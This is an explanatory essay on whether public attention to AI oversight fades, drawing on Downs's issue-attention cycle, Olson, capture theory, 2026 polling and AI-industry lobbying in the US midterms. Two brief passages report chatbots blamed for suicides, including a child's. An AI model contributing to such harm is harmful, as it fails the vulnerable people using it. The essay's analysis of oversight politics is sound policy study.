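# Keeping public attention on AI oversight once benefits are taken for granted

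## What is the worry about AI oversight and public attention?

AI oversight consists of the organizations, laws and standing procedures used to test, audit, investigate or restrain companies building advanced AI. The worry that it will weaken over time comes from political science and is older than AI. Oversight of a risky technology makes many people slightly safer, but it restricts a few companies that have a lot at stake. The public notices the rules mostly around the time of a scare, while the companies deal with them every day. If officials respond to whoever is paying attention, oversight that a government set up after a scare may be considerably weaker ten years later, even though hardly any voters asked for that.

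As of December 2026, AI oversight takes four main forms. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test advanced models. Developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. California law requires the largest developers to publish one. The same law requires them to report serious incidents to the state. The newest form is the outside audit, in which an independent firm checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Most of these audits have not happened yet.

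The argument that all this may decay runs in five steps:

1. An alarm produces oversight. An accident, a scandal or a startling new product frightens people, and governments respond with a law or a new body.
2. Public attention then fades, though the danger may not have. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.
3. The regulated companies keep watching, because the rules still cost them money.
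4. Officials respond to whoever is watching.
5. Oversight weakens. Repeal is the visible way. Smaller budgets, softer enforcement and rules that fall behind the technology are harder to see, and outsiders may learn of them only at the next failure.

Each step could be true while the next is false. For example, the public might lose interest in a law while officials keep enforcing it out of habit or professional pride. The best-known version of the argument also concerns laws that have not passed yet. Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, advises opponents of a new rule to answer a shocking event with a call for more study, since delay lets public attention subside. Cameron also stresses how hard it is to get anything through American politics. That difficulty hurts a proposal but protects an existing law, because opponents need a new act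 to remove it. They don't need a new act to get a budget trimmed or an inspection skipped, which is why the fifth step covers much more than repeal.

### Who gains and who pays

An interest is diffuse when it is spread over very many people who each gain or lose little, and concentrated when a few people or firms each have much to gain or lose. James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, built a theory of regulation on this difference in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He classified policies by whether their benefits and costs were diffuse or concentrated, and expected each of the four combinations to produce a different kind of politics. DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), lists Wilson's names for the four combinations. In The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), a political scientist wrote that those who teach public policy still use the scheme widely.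 The examples below follow Cameron's chapter.

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules, with unions on one side and employers on the other | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes, which helps taxpayers in general and hurts the few who use them |
| **Costs spread** | Client politics: sugar price supports, which enrich a few growers and cost each shopper a little | Majoritarian politics: the creation of Social Security in 1935, with neither side well organized |

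AI safety rules roughly fit the top right cell. A duty to test a model or report an incident takes staff time at a handful of developers and may delay a product. Everyone gets a small share of the protection, for example against a cyberattack that a model would have made easier. Wilson named this cell for the political entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who organizes people who would not have organized themselves.

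Cameron calls a group organized if it understands its interests, can turn them into a practical program, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians. AI companies easily meet this definition. "Future victims of gun violence", one of his examples, don't, because they don't yet know who they are, and neither do the future victims of an AI accident. Cameron says people "usually can't" enact or sustain a program when only its opponents are organized. The one important exception he allows is that politicians may look after an unorganized public if they think it is likely enough to get angry and vote on the issue later.

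Wilson was more cautious than his table suggests. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test theories he thought misguided, chiefly "capture" theory, which holds that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. DeLong reports that Wilson found the theory much too simple. He gave weight to the professional training of an agency's staff, its fear of scandal, and ideas its executives had picked up in college. He thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as useful as a single explanation of disease. So the table gives a reason to expect trouble for AI rules, but it can't establish that trouble will come.

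AI also fits the cell imperfectly, partly because the companies do not form one bloc. AI investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 US midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This split moves AI somewhat toward interest-group politics, though that may not help the public much. Cameron gives the example of telecommunications, where cable and satellite companies fight over the rules and consumers take no effective part.

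Some harms fall on people who know they are affected. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for Gallup that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area and that 48% of Americans strongly oppose one. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Neighbors and workers are far easier to organize than the general public. But they want cheaper electricity, quiet or job security, and it is unclear whether a campaign against a data center improves the testing of the models that run inside it.

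The costs are also less concentrated than the cell implies, since every user waits if a rule delays a useful model. DeLong passes on an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, which applies to AI with some force, that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Cameron goes further and drops the distinction between concentrated and diffuse stakes, arguing that politics itself shapes who bears the costs. He keeps Wilson's four kinds of politics but sorts issues by which side is organized. That may be the better approach for AI oversight, since organization can change within a few years even when the underlying stakes do not.

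### Attention and concern

In polls, large majorities of Americans express concern about AI. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 91% of respondents considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

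These figures measure concern, which is what people say about an issue when a pollster asks. Attention, which political scientists also call salience, is how many people follow the issue, how often, and how much it affects what they do. The chain of claims above depends on attention, which can be close to zero for years even while concern stays high.

Pollsters usually measure public attention by asking a question without listing possible answers. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. From January to July 2026, the category "Advancement of computers/technology" reached 1% only in April and rounded to less than 1% in the other six months. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. A few people worried about AI may be counted in other categories, such as unemployment, but that category was also at 1% in July.

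Polls by AP-NORC and Gallup together suggest that the public readily agrees AI matters once someone brings it up. When AP-NORC asked adults in October which issues were among the most important to their vote, 35% included AI, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care, according to EconoTimes. This is a generous measure because people could choose as many issues as they liked. Gallup's measure is stricter, but it stops in July, before the autumn's news. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the top issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

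Officials act on what they believe voters care about. In spring 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staff barely differed on AI, at 7% and 5%.

However, public concern can matter even when people aren't acting on it. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* argues that a scandal can rouse existing opinion and help people overcome the difficulty of organizing. On that view, a scandal could mobilize the 86% who want safety standards. A politician who expects this has a reason not to weaken oversight even in a quiet year, which is Cameron's exception again. One of the main disputes is how strong that reason is compared with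 pressure from a well-funded lobby.

### Two things people can take for granted

One threat to oversight is AI's usefulness, because once people and governments rely on a technology, restraint starts to feel like losing something they already have. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes governments making this kind of shift. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI famous, the G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct for AI developers that heavily emphasized risk. Its 2025 statement on AI dealt with prosperity, adoption and energy, and did not contain the word "safety". Kraus thought AI's growing record of profit and practical benefit had helped the industry's lobbying. But he listed it as one of several causes, after the change of administration in Washington and alongside competition with China, so the episode is weak evidence that usefulness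 alone wears down oversight. The American public also remained unconvinced that AI was a benefit. In the poll that The Star reported in March 2026, 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

The other is the success of oversight itself. When a test stops a dangerous release, the harm never happens, so nobody can point to the person it saved. A run of quiet years looks much the same whether the overseer prevented disasters or there were never going to be any. A legislator looking for savings can therefore wonder in good faith whether the oversight prevented anything.

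These two kinds of complacency need different remedies. If people are complacent because AI is useful, they may remember the danger and still find the precaution too burdensome. Someone defending oversight then has to reduce the burden or show that it is smaller than people think. If people are complacent because the precaution's success is invisible, they have forgotten what it is for, and evidence such as published test results and near misses would help. Both could happen at once, and AI's popularity as a tool would then make oversight seem more burdensome while the benefits of oversight became harder to see.

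### When loosening is no loss

Erosion, meaning a loss in what an oversight institution can do or does, is not always bad for the public. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938 to regulate the young American airline industry. The board controlled which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. As Cameron tells it, the board used these powers until the late 1970s to run a cartel by opposing new airlines and lower fares, long after the industry had stopped needing protection. Deregulation followed, and the board closed in 1985. The public gained from the board's loss of power. The airlines' comfort under the board also suggests that an industry's dislike of a rule is a poor test of its value, since established firms sometimes gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

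Safety regulators can be too cautious for reasons that have little to do with safety. Wilson thought that agencies write rules for unlikely events mainly to protect themselves from scandal. In DeLong's summary, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration dreads approving another drug like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects around 1960. People don't see it as a catastrophe in the same way when patients die waiting for an unapproved drug. Those patients are as hard to identify as the people a good rule saves.

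The same could happen with AI. A rule written during a scare may require tests that turn out to measure nothing useful, or hold back a medical tool over a risk that later research rules out. Dropping such a rule would be a correction. Whether dropping a rule is a correction or a loss depends on what harm it was still preventing and what burdens it imposed. A regulator that has stopped collecting evidence will have trouble judging either.

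## Does public attention to a danger always fade, and where does AI stand?

Public attention to a danger usually falls after a peak, but it can stay above its earlier level, and some dangers return to the news repeatedly. AI is hard to place in this pattern because attention to it may not have peaked yet. Most Americans say AI worries them, but very few name it when pollsters ask about the country's biggest problem.

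### Downs's five stages

The best-known account of fading attention comes from an essay about pollution. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, noticed that American interest in the environment had risen much faster than the environment itself had changed. He argued that a big domestic problem rarely holds the public's attention for long, even if it remains largely unsolved. Interest in it passes through five stages, almost always in the same order but at varying speeds:

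1. **Pre-problem.** The bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often worse at this stage than they will be when the public notices.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, frighten people. They also come to believe that society can fix the problem fairly quickly, partly because voters press politicians to promise a solution.
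3. **Realizing the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and would require sacrifices from large groups. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
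5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

On this account, people lose interest in a danger partly because they have learned what they would have to give up to address it. The more they rely on AI, the sooner they might lose interest in its dangers.

The fifth stage also differs from the first. Downs wrote that the institutions and programs created during the alarm "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in the 1960s to fight poverty. It was still running in 1972, although poverty was no longer a central public issue. But Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although programs the office had started, such as Head Start for preschool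 children, survived.

### Three conditions, applied to AI

Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do generally share three characteristics, at least to some degree.

First, most people do not suffer from the problem nearly as much as a minority does. He was thinking of problems such as poverty and unemployment, which hurt millions of people but usually less than 15% of the population. AI seems to fit so far. The people it has seriously harmed, such as families who blame a chatbot for a child's suicide, are a small minority. Saad reports that 27% of US workers told Gallup they worry about technology making their jobs obsolete. That is well above 15%, but most of these workers are presumably still employed. If AI put a large share of them out of work, it would no longer fit this condition.

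An AI catastrophe fits the condition oddly, because it could harm almost everybody but has not yet harmed anyone. The condition concerns what people already feel, so it suggests that it will be hard to keep public attention on a danger that is entirely in the future, even one that threatens everyone.

Second, the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority of people or a powerful minority. AI arguably meets both versions. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reported a Pew survey in which 49% of Americans said they use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33% in 2024. The AI companies, which also spend heavily on politics, are a powerful minority. However, the kind of restriction matters a lot. Drivers can't easily get rid of smog while keeping their cars, but chatbot users would hardly notice whether the developer had hired an outside auditor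 or reported an incident to the state. For oversight of that kind, the third stage may be mild, because ordinary users would find they had little to give up. They would feel a pause in AI development much more.

Third, the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. AI clearly does not meet this condition at the moment. Accidents and new abilities keep it in the news, and a single resignation from an AI company dominated public discussion for days in September 2026. But the audits and incident reports used in AI oversight make dull reading, so attention to AI could stay high for years while hardly anyone follows what its overseers do.

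This third condition is also close to circular, because saying that people stop watching a problem once it is no longer exciting explains little. Downs's example was the urban riots, which held the public's attention while television showed them every night and lost it when the riots, or the coverage, stopped. The first two conditions explain more, and they suggest that AI could go through the cycle, perhaps later than a less eventful subject would.

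### What remains after the peak

Downs relied on his own observation of American politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for his pattern in data on the organization of the US federal government. Governments often set up a new office when they start a program and reorganize it when they change course, so Peters and Hogwood used these changes as a sign of political attention. They classified 2,071 changes made between March 1933 and July 1982 as initiations (new organizations), successions (one organization replacing another) or terminations (organizations abolished without replacement).

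Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defense in the 1940s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and energy and the environment in the 1970s. Some peaks were much sharper than others. The 1970s accounted for 67% of all changes in environmental organizations but only 29% of those in natural resources, where almost as many occurred in the 1930s.

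Government activity then fell, but in the five areas Peters and Hogwood compared, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. If attention simply rose and fell, activity should have returned to about its old level. They say it stayed higher because the first surge leaves organizations behind. An agency's staff want to keep their jobs, and the people it serves want to keep their benefits. Nobody has to persuade the government again that the problem is its responsibility. The organizations that public attention helped create can therefore carry on even when that attention falls a long way.

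The 66% figure is weaker than it looks. The data could show a before and an after only for areas that peaked in the middle of the period, which excluded most of them. The five areas included education, although the authors' own table puts its peak in the 1970s, at the end of the data. They did not include housing, which peaked in the 1940s. The periods also differ in length. The "1930s" cover less than seven years, because the records start in 1933, while the "1970s" run until mid-1982. Anyone who divides the published counts by the number of years gets a more mixed picture:

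| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Government activity rose in three areas and fell in two. Even the largest rise may have had more to do with the Cold War than with attention. The evidence supports only the more modest claim that the government remained active in all five areas after the peak decade, though the records for welfare and transportation cover only about twelve more years.

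The study also can't show whether the surviving organizations did their jobs. Replacing a strong regulator with a weak one counted as activity, and so did abolishing a regulator. An agency left unchanged for twenty years produced no events, however well or badly it worked. Much of the later activity consisted of replacements, which in commerce rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood thought some replacements fixed mistakes that a government inevitably makes when it does a lot in a short time, while others reflected new political priorities or a problem that had gone away. So activity after a peak could mean that the government was fixing, expanding or cutting back its earlier work.

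They also compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls that had asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public attention, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Government activity peaked first only in welfare. Measuring by decade is imprecise, since the public could become alarmed and lose interest within one decade. Still, AI looks unusual by this standard, because governments set up AI safety institutes and passed the first AI laws when about 1% of Americans or fewer named technology as the top problem.

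### Cycles, bursts and steps

In 1993, the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a different account of how issues rise and fall, called punctuated equilibrium. In their theory, policy on a subject changes little for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. During the quiet periods, a small circle of officials, companies and experts runs the policy, and other people regard it as a technical matter. The quiet ends when someone changes how people see the issue, and politicians and institutions that had left it alone take it up. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces both the stability and the sudden changes partly to the limited attention of governments and people. A legislature can't debate everything at once, so it leaves most subjects to specialists most of the time.

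If that is right, public inattention is the normal condition of nearly every policy, including policies that work well. It is then more useful to ask who will be in the small circle when people stop paying attention to AI oversight than whether they will stop. The theory also doesn't predict whether the next burst of attention will make rules stricter or looser. An AI accident could tighten them, while a story about a rule that kept a useful medical tool from patients could loosen them.

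Other researchers have criticized the cycle itself, and Gupta and Jenkins-Smith collected several of their criticisms in 2015. One is that Downs proposed more stages than the facts require. Another is that he ignored links between issues, which can raise or suppress attention. Such links could matter for AI, because a person who cares about jobs or electricity bills may start following AI for that reason. A third is that new institutions can sustain attention, for example by publishing findings that reporters cover. Downs said that institutions outlast the alarm, but he gave them little part in maintaining public interest.

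Attention does not always fade. Holt and Barkemeyer found in 2012 that media coverage of climate change had gone through a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development had jumped to new levels and stayed there. A decline in attention can also be reasonable if the danger has shrunk. In a 2005 study of US states, Johnson and colleagues found signs that public concern eased when environmental policy came with a real drop in water pollution.

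The environment is probably the best precedent for AI, since it also has wide public support but gets little day-to-day attention. Downs expected it to have a longer cycle of public attention than most issues, according to *All the Leaves Are Brown* in the Claremont Review of Books. Large majorities of Americans valued the environment, but most did not follow the details of particular policies, according to the National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996). They gave legislators a broad sense of direction instead. If people treat AI the same way, its low ranking on a list of voting issues may be a poor guide to whether they would accept weaker protection.

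### Concern about AI has grown

Five years of polling show no decline in concern about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys that used random samples, and all five found more negative than positive views. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be badly misleading.

Pew has the longest comparison. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one is up from about two to one in November 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording.

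Wording affects how large the gap looks. In the 2026 Pew survey, 37% chose a middle answer, and Roser notes that many people choose one when it is offered. But people with strong opinions also lean negative. In an Ipsos survey that October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Many Americans are also concerned about the pace of AI development and about extreme risks. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned. In a Chapman University survey, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change (Marketplace, 2026, *AI is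 high on the list of what Americans fear most*).

These answers don't show how often people think about AI. The party figures may matter more. Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. An issue that worries people in both parties has possible defenders in both, but neither party gains much by campaigning on it against the other.

### Attention to AI has been low, with one large surge

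Before 2026 the public paid little attention to AI as a danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, in June 2025. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. The paper also found that few people had searched online for "AI extinction", even after prominent scientists and executives signed a statement about that risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

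Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to mobilize, then tested messages on 1,063 people to find the one most likely to achieve that. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. They think extinction messages did worst because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

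A year later, in early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post drew 159 million views and brought a subject most people had dismissed as fantasy to the center of conversation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that attention surged further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

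In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) asked why this warning had spread when many earlier ones had not. He thought that a year of AI incidents and scientific breakthroughs had already made people outside the industry uneasy, and that Coxon's post then gave them a simple, frightening story. This explanation fits the second stage of the cycle, in which a series of events prepares the public for alarm. It also suggests that the 2025 message tests, even if sound at the time, did not establish how people would react once the news had changed.

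How long the surge lasted is unclear. A count of views shows how far one post traveled in a short time. It doesn't show how many different people read the post, or whether they were still thinking about it in October. The polls taken before the November midterm elections give an indirect answer, and they suggest that AI did not displace the usual issues:

- CNBC asked 1,000 registered voters in October for the most important issues facing the country. The four they named most often were government corruption (36%), the cost of food (34%), protecting democracy (23%) and the price of gas (23%), according to Political Wire's *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (2026).
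- The economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in a Gallup poll, as Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported.
- The economy also came first in a Pew survey that Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, described.

An election season is a hard test, though, because the parties spend those weeks telling voters which issues matter. In AP-NORC's October poll, about a third of adults counted AI among their most important voting issues. There is no August result for the same question, so nobody can tell whether September's events raised that share.

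The alarm in September seems to have had little effect on the share of people who think AI is moving too fast, which was 63% in Pew's February survey and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. The surveys came from different pollsters, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. But if the figures are roughly comparable, the alarm mostly drew attention to a worry people already had.

### Do people who use AI want less oversight?

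Concern about AI has so far risen along with its use, whereas it should have fallen if AI's benefits made people complacent. Pew found that American adults viewed AI very negatively while using it more than ever (Landymore, 2026, *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*). Gallup found a similar pattern between countries. People in rich countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more afraid of what it would bring, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

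This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which people try AI, like it and stop being afraid, but it doesn't rule out a subtler version. The figures describe whole populations, so regular users could still be the least worried people in a worried country. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in many other ways, such as how their newspapers cover technology and how much their office workers have to lose. And a person can dislike what AI is doing to society but still oppose any rule that would slow down the tool they use at work.

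A better test would be to ask regular users and people who never use AI the same question about regulation, then follow both groups for several years. A single survey would not be enough, because people who distrust AI may avoid it, in which case users would look more relaxed even if using AI had changed nobody's mind. Repeated interviews could show whether people become less willing to accept rules for AI after they start using it. Until someone runs such a study, the idea that useful AI wears down support for oversight is plausible but untested.

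### Which stage is AI in?

In December 2026, the American public is probably somewhere between the first stage and the second. Concern is widespread, experts have been alarmed for years, and there was a burst of alarm in September. But hardly anyone named technology as the country's top problem in the first seven months of the year, and the autumn polls don't suggest that AI overtook the cost of living. The September alarm also came with no obvious sign of the confidence in a quick solution that Downs expected to accompany it.

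Another reading is that AI is already in the last stage. On this view, the second stage came in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and governments held summits on AI safety. The decline followed in 2025, as those governments turned to growth and competition, and September 2026 was one of the revivals that Downs described. The search data are evidence against this reading, since they suggest that the alarm of 2023 was much stronger among officials and experts than among the public. But they are not strong evidence, because they come from a single paper and cover only a few search terms.

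Treating AI as one issue may also be a mistake. Lost jobs, data centers, human extinction and chatbots that harm children have different victims and remedies, and public attention to each could rise and fall at its own pace. A campaign about one of them might keep AI in the news without helping the people who test advanced models.

Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem is a fairly easy way to narrow this down. If the share of people naming AI or technology jumped after September 2026 and then fell over the following months, that would look like the start of a normal cycle. If the share never moved, even 159 million views did not make AI a leading public issue, and any peak is still to come.

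## Why do companies keep watching when the public stops?

Companies keep watching because a rule that hardly affects any one citizen can cost a single firm hundreds of millions of dollars, and because they employ people to track such rules. This makes it much easier for them to organize, but doesn't guarantee they get what they want. In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and investors organized on a large scale, but they spent much of their money fighting each other and achieved little.

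### Olson's argument

The American economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would naturally form a group to pursue it. Olson thought this was wrong for large groups, even if every member understood the interest and wanted the result. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some gains go to everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to win them. If a campaign gets a safety rule passed, the rule protects people who gave money and people who didn't.
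2. A contributor bears the full cost of their own contribution but receives only a share of what it achieves.
3. In a large group that share is tiny, and one contribution makes no noticeable difference. A self-interested member does better by leaving the effort to others. Everyone is in the same position, so the group may do nothing.
4. In a small group, one member's share can be large enough to justify paying for the whole effort alone. Members can also see who isn't paying and put pressure on them.

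Suppose a testing rule costs each of five AI companies $200 million a year and is worth $10 a year to each of 300 million people. In total, the rule would cost the companies $1 billion a year and benefit the public by $3 billion. If that benefit came entirely from saving lives, valued at $10 million each, the rule would save 300 people a year.

Suppose a $5 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of repeal by ten percentage points. To one company, that is worth a tenth of $200 million, or $20 million in the first year alone, so the company would fund the campaign even if the other four gave nothing. An equally effective $5 million campaign to defend the rule would be worth $300 million to the public, and two cents from each person would more than cover it. But the campaign is worth only $1 to any one person, and one person's two cents would not determine whether it is funded. Reading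 about the rule for an afternoon would take more than $10 worth of most people's time. So although the public gains three times what the companies lose from the rule, only the companies have a reason to hire a lobbyist.

Olson knew that large groups sometimes organize. He thought they usually did so by compelling people to join, as some unions did, or by offering benefits only to members, such as a professional journal or cheap insurance. People are also less selfish than the third step assumes. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of laboratory experiments found that people typically began by contributing about half of what would have been best for their group, but contributed less in later rounds. Goodwill may therefore support a campaign better during an alarm than ten years later.

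### What makes the watching last

A company that hires lobbyists for one fight still has them when the next one starts. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted 324 federal lobbyists working for six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, about two for every three members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. Lobbyists and political experts told the Financial Times that the AI industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

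Companies also know more about their own systems than anyone else. An official who wants to write a workable test for an AI model will probably have to ask the people who built it, and a busy legislator may welcome a draft amendment from someone who understands the subject. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing work those legislators have no time for.

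An official who hopes to work for an AI company might go easy on it, and a former official can sell access to old colleagues. In 2012, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying partly for contacts. But the hope of a private job can also make officials tougher. DeHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, possibly because hard cases let them show future employers what they could do. An AI regulator could therefore lose some of its best staff if moves between government and industry were banned.

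### Does the regulator end up serving the industry?

The two classic accounts of capture disagree about when a regulator begins to serve its industry. The political scientist Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), thought American regulatory commissions went through a life cycle. Reformers campaign for years until they win a law. The young commission is keen but inexperienced, and it faces well-prepared companies just as its supporters move on to other causes. In maturity it avoids conflict and acts more as the industry's manager than its police officer. In old age it mainly protects existing arrangements, until a scandal or emergency forces a change.

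The economist George Stigler took a more cynical view in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a government can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which seemed to depend a good deal on political interests and not just road safety. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

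Bernstein's account suggests that AI oversight will start out well and decline over decades. Stigler's suggests looking at who originally wanted the rules. Some critics already suspect Anthropic, which favors stronger rules, of wanting to hold back its rivals. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, made this argument in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, but California's requirement to publish a safety framework applies only to the largest developers, so it puts no direct burden on a small new rival.

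Neither account makes capture inevitable. The Civil Aeronautics Board had long protected the airlines, yet Congress deregulated the industry over the objections of most large carriers. If the airlines had controlled their regulator, they should have been able to preserve that protection. Stigler's account also doesn't easily explain the environmental and safety agencies of the 1970s, which imposed heavy costs on companies that hadn't asked to be regulated.

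Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars diagnosed capture too readily. They wanted proof that industry pressure had moved policy away from the public interest, and a decision that favors industry is not enough to show that. They also separated strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves it worth having. In the example above, if the companies persuaded the regulator to drop half the tests, the public might still gain $1.5 billion a year, and abolishing the regulator would lose that gain.

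### How large groups win anyway

Gunnar Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), argued that diffuse interests do far better than Olson's theory implies. Policies need a public justification, and a company that is obviously asking for a favor has trouble supplying one. Companies therefore look for allies who can plausibly speak for consumers, patients or workers, and officials and activists may take up a diffuse interest even when the people who share it have hardly organized. AI lobbyists face the same constraint. They can't easily argue that testing is expensive for them, so they argue that a rule would hurt small businesses or help China, and other people can check whether those arguments are right.

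Business power also changes over time. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) described how American business lost a long series of fights over consumer, environmental and safety laws from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, then recovered by organizing much better. He thought the economy mattered a lot, because people were more willing to impose costs on business when they took prosperity for granted. If he was right, a recession could do more damage to AI oversight than a decline in attention to AI.

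The best evidence on money in lobbying comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), for which Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for up to four years. The side with more money did not win much more often, partly because rich and poor groups often work on the same side of an issue. Another reason is that existing policy already reflects the influence of earlier money, so a study of attempts to change it will miss some of what money has bought. On most issues policy did not change at all, so whoever was defending it usually won. That is encouraging for AI oversight laws that have already passed, at least where weakening them would take a new law.

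### AI money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

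Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

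WYSU (2026) reported that the $20 million Anthropic announced in February went to the network's nonprofit arm, and Earle reported another $20 million in late July. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. The condition may have had less effect than it appears, because when a gift pays for a nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit has more of its other money left for campaigns.

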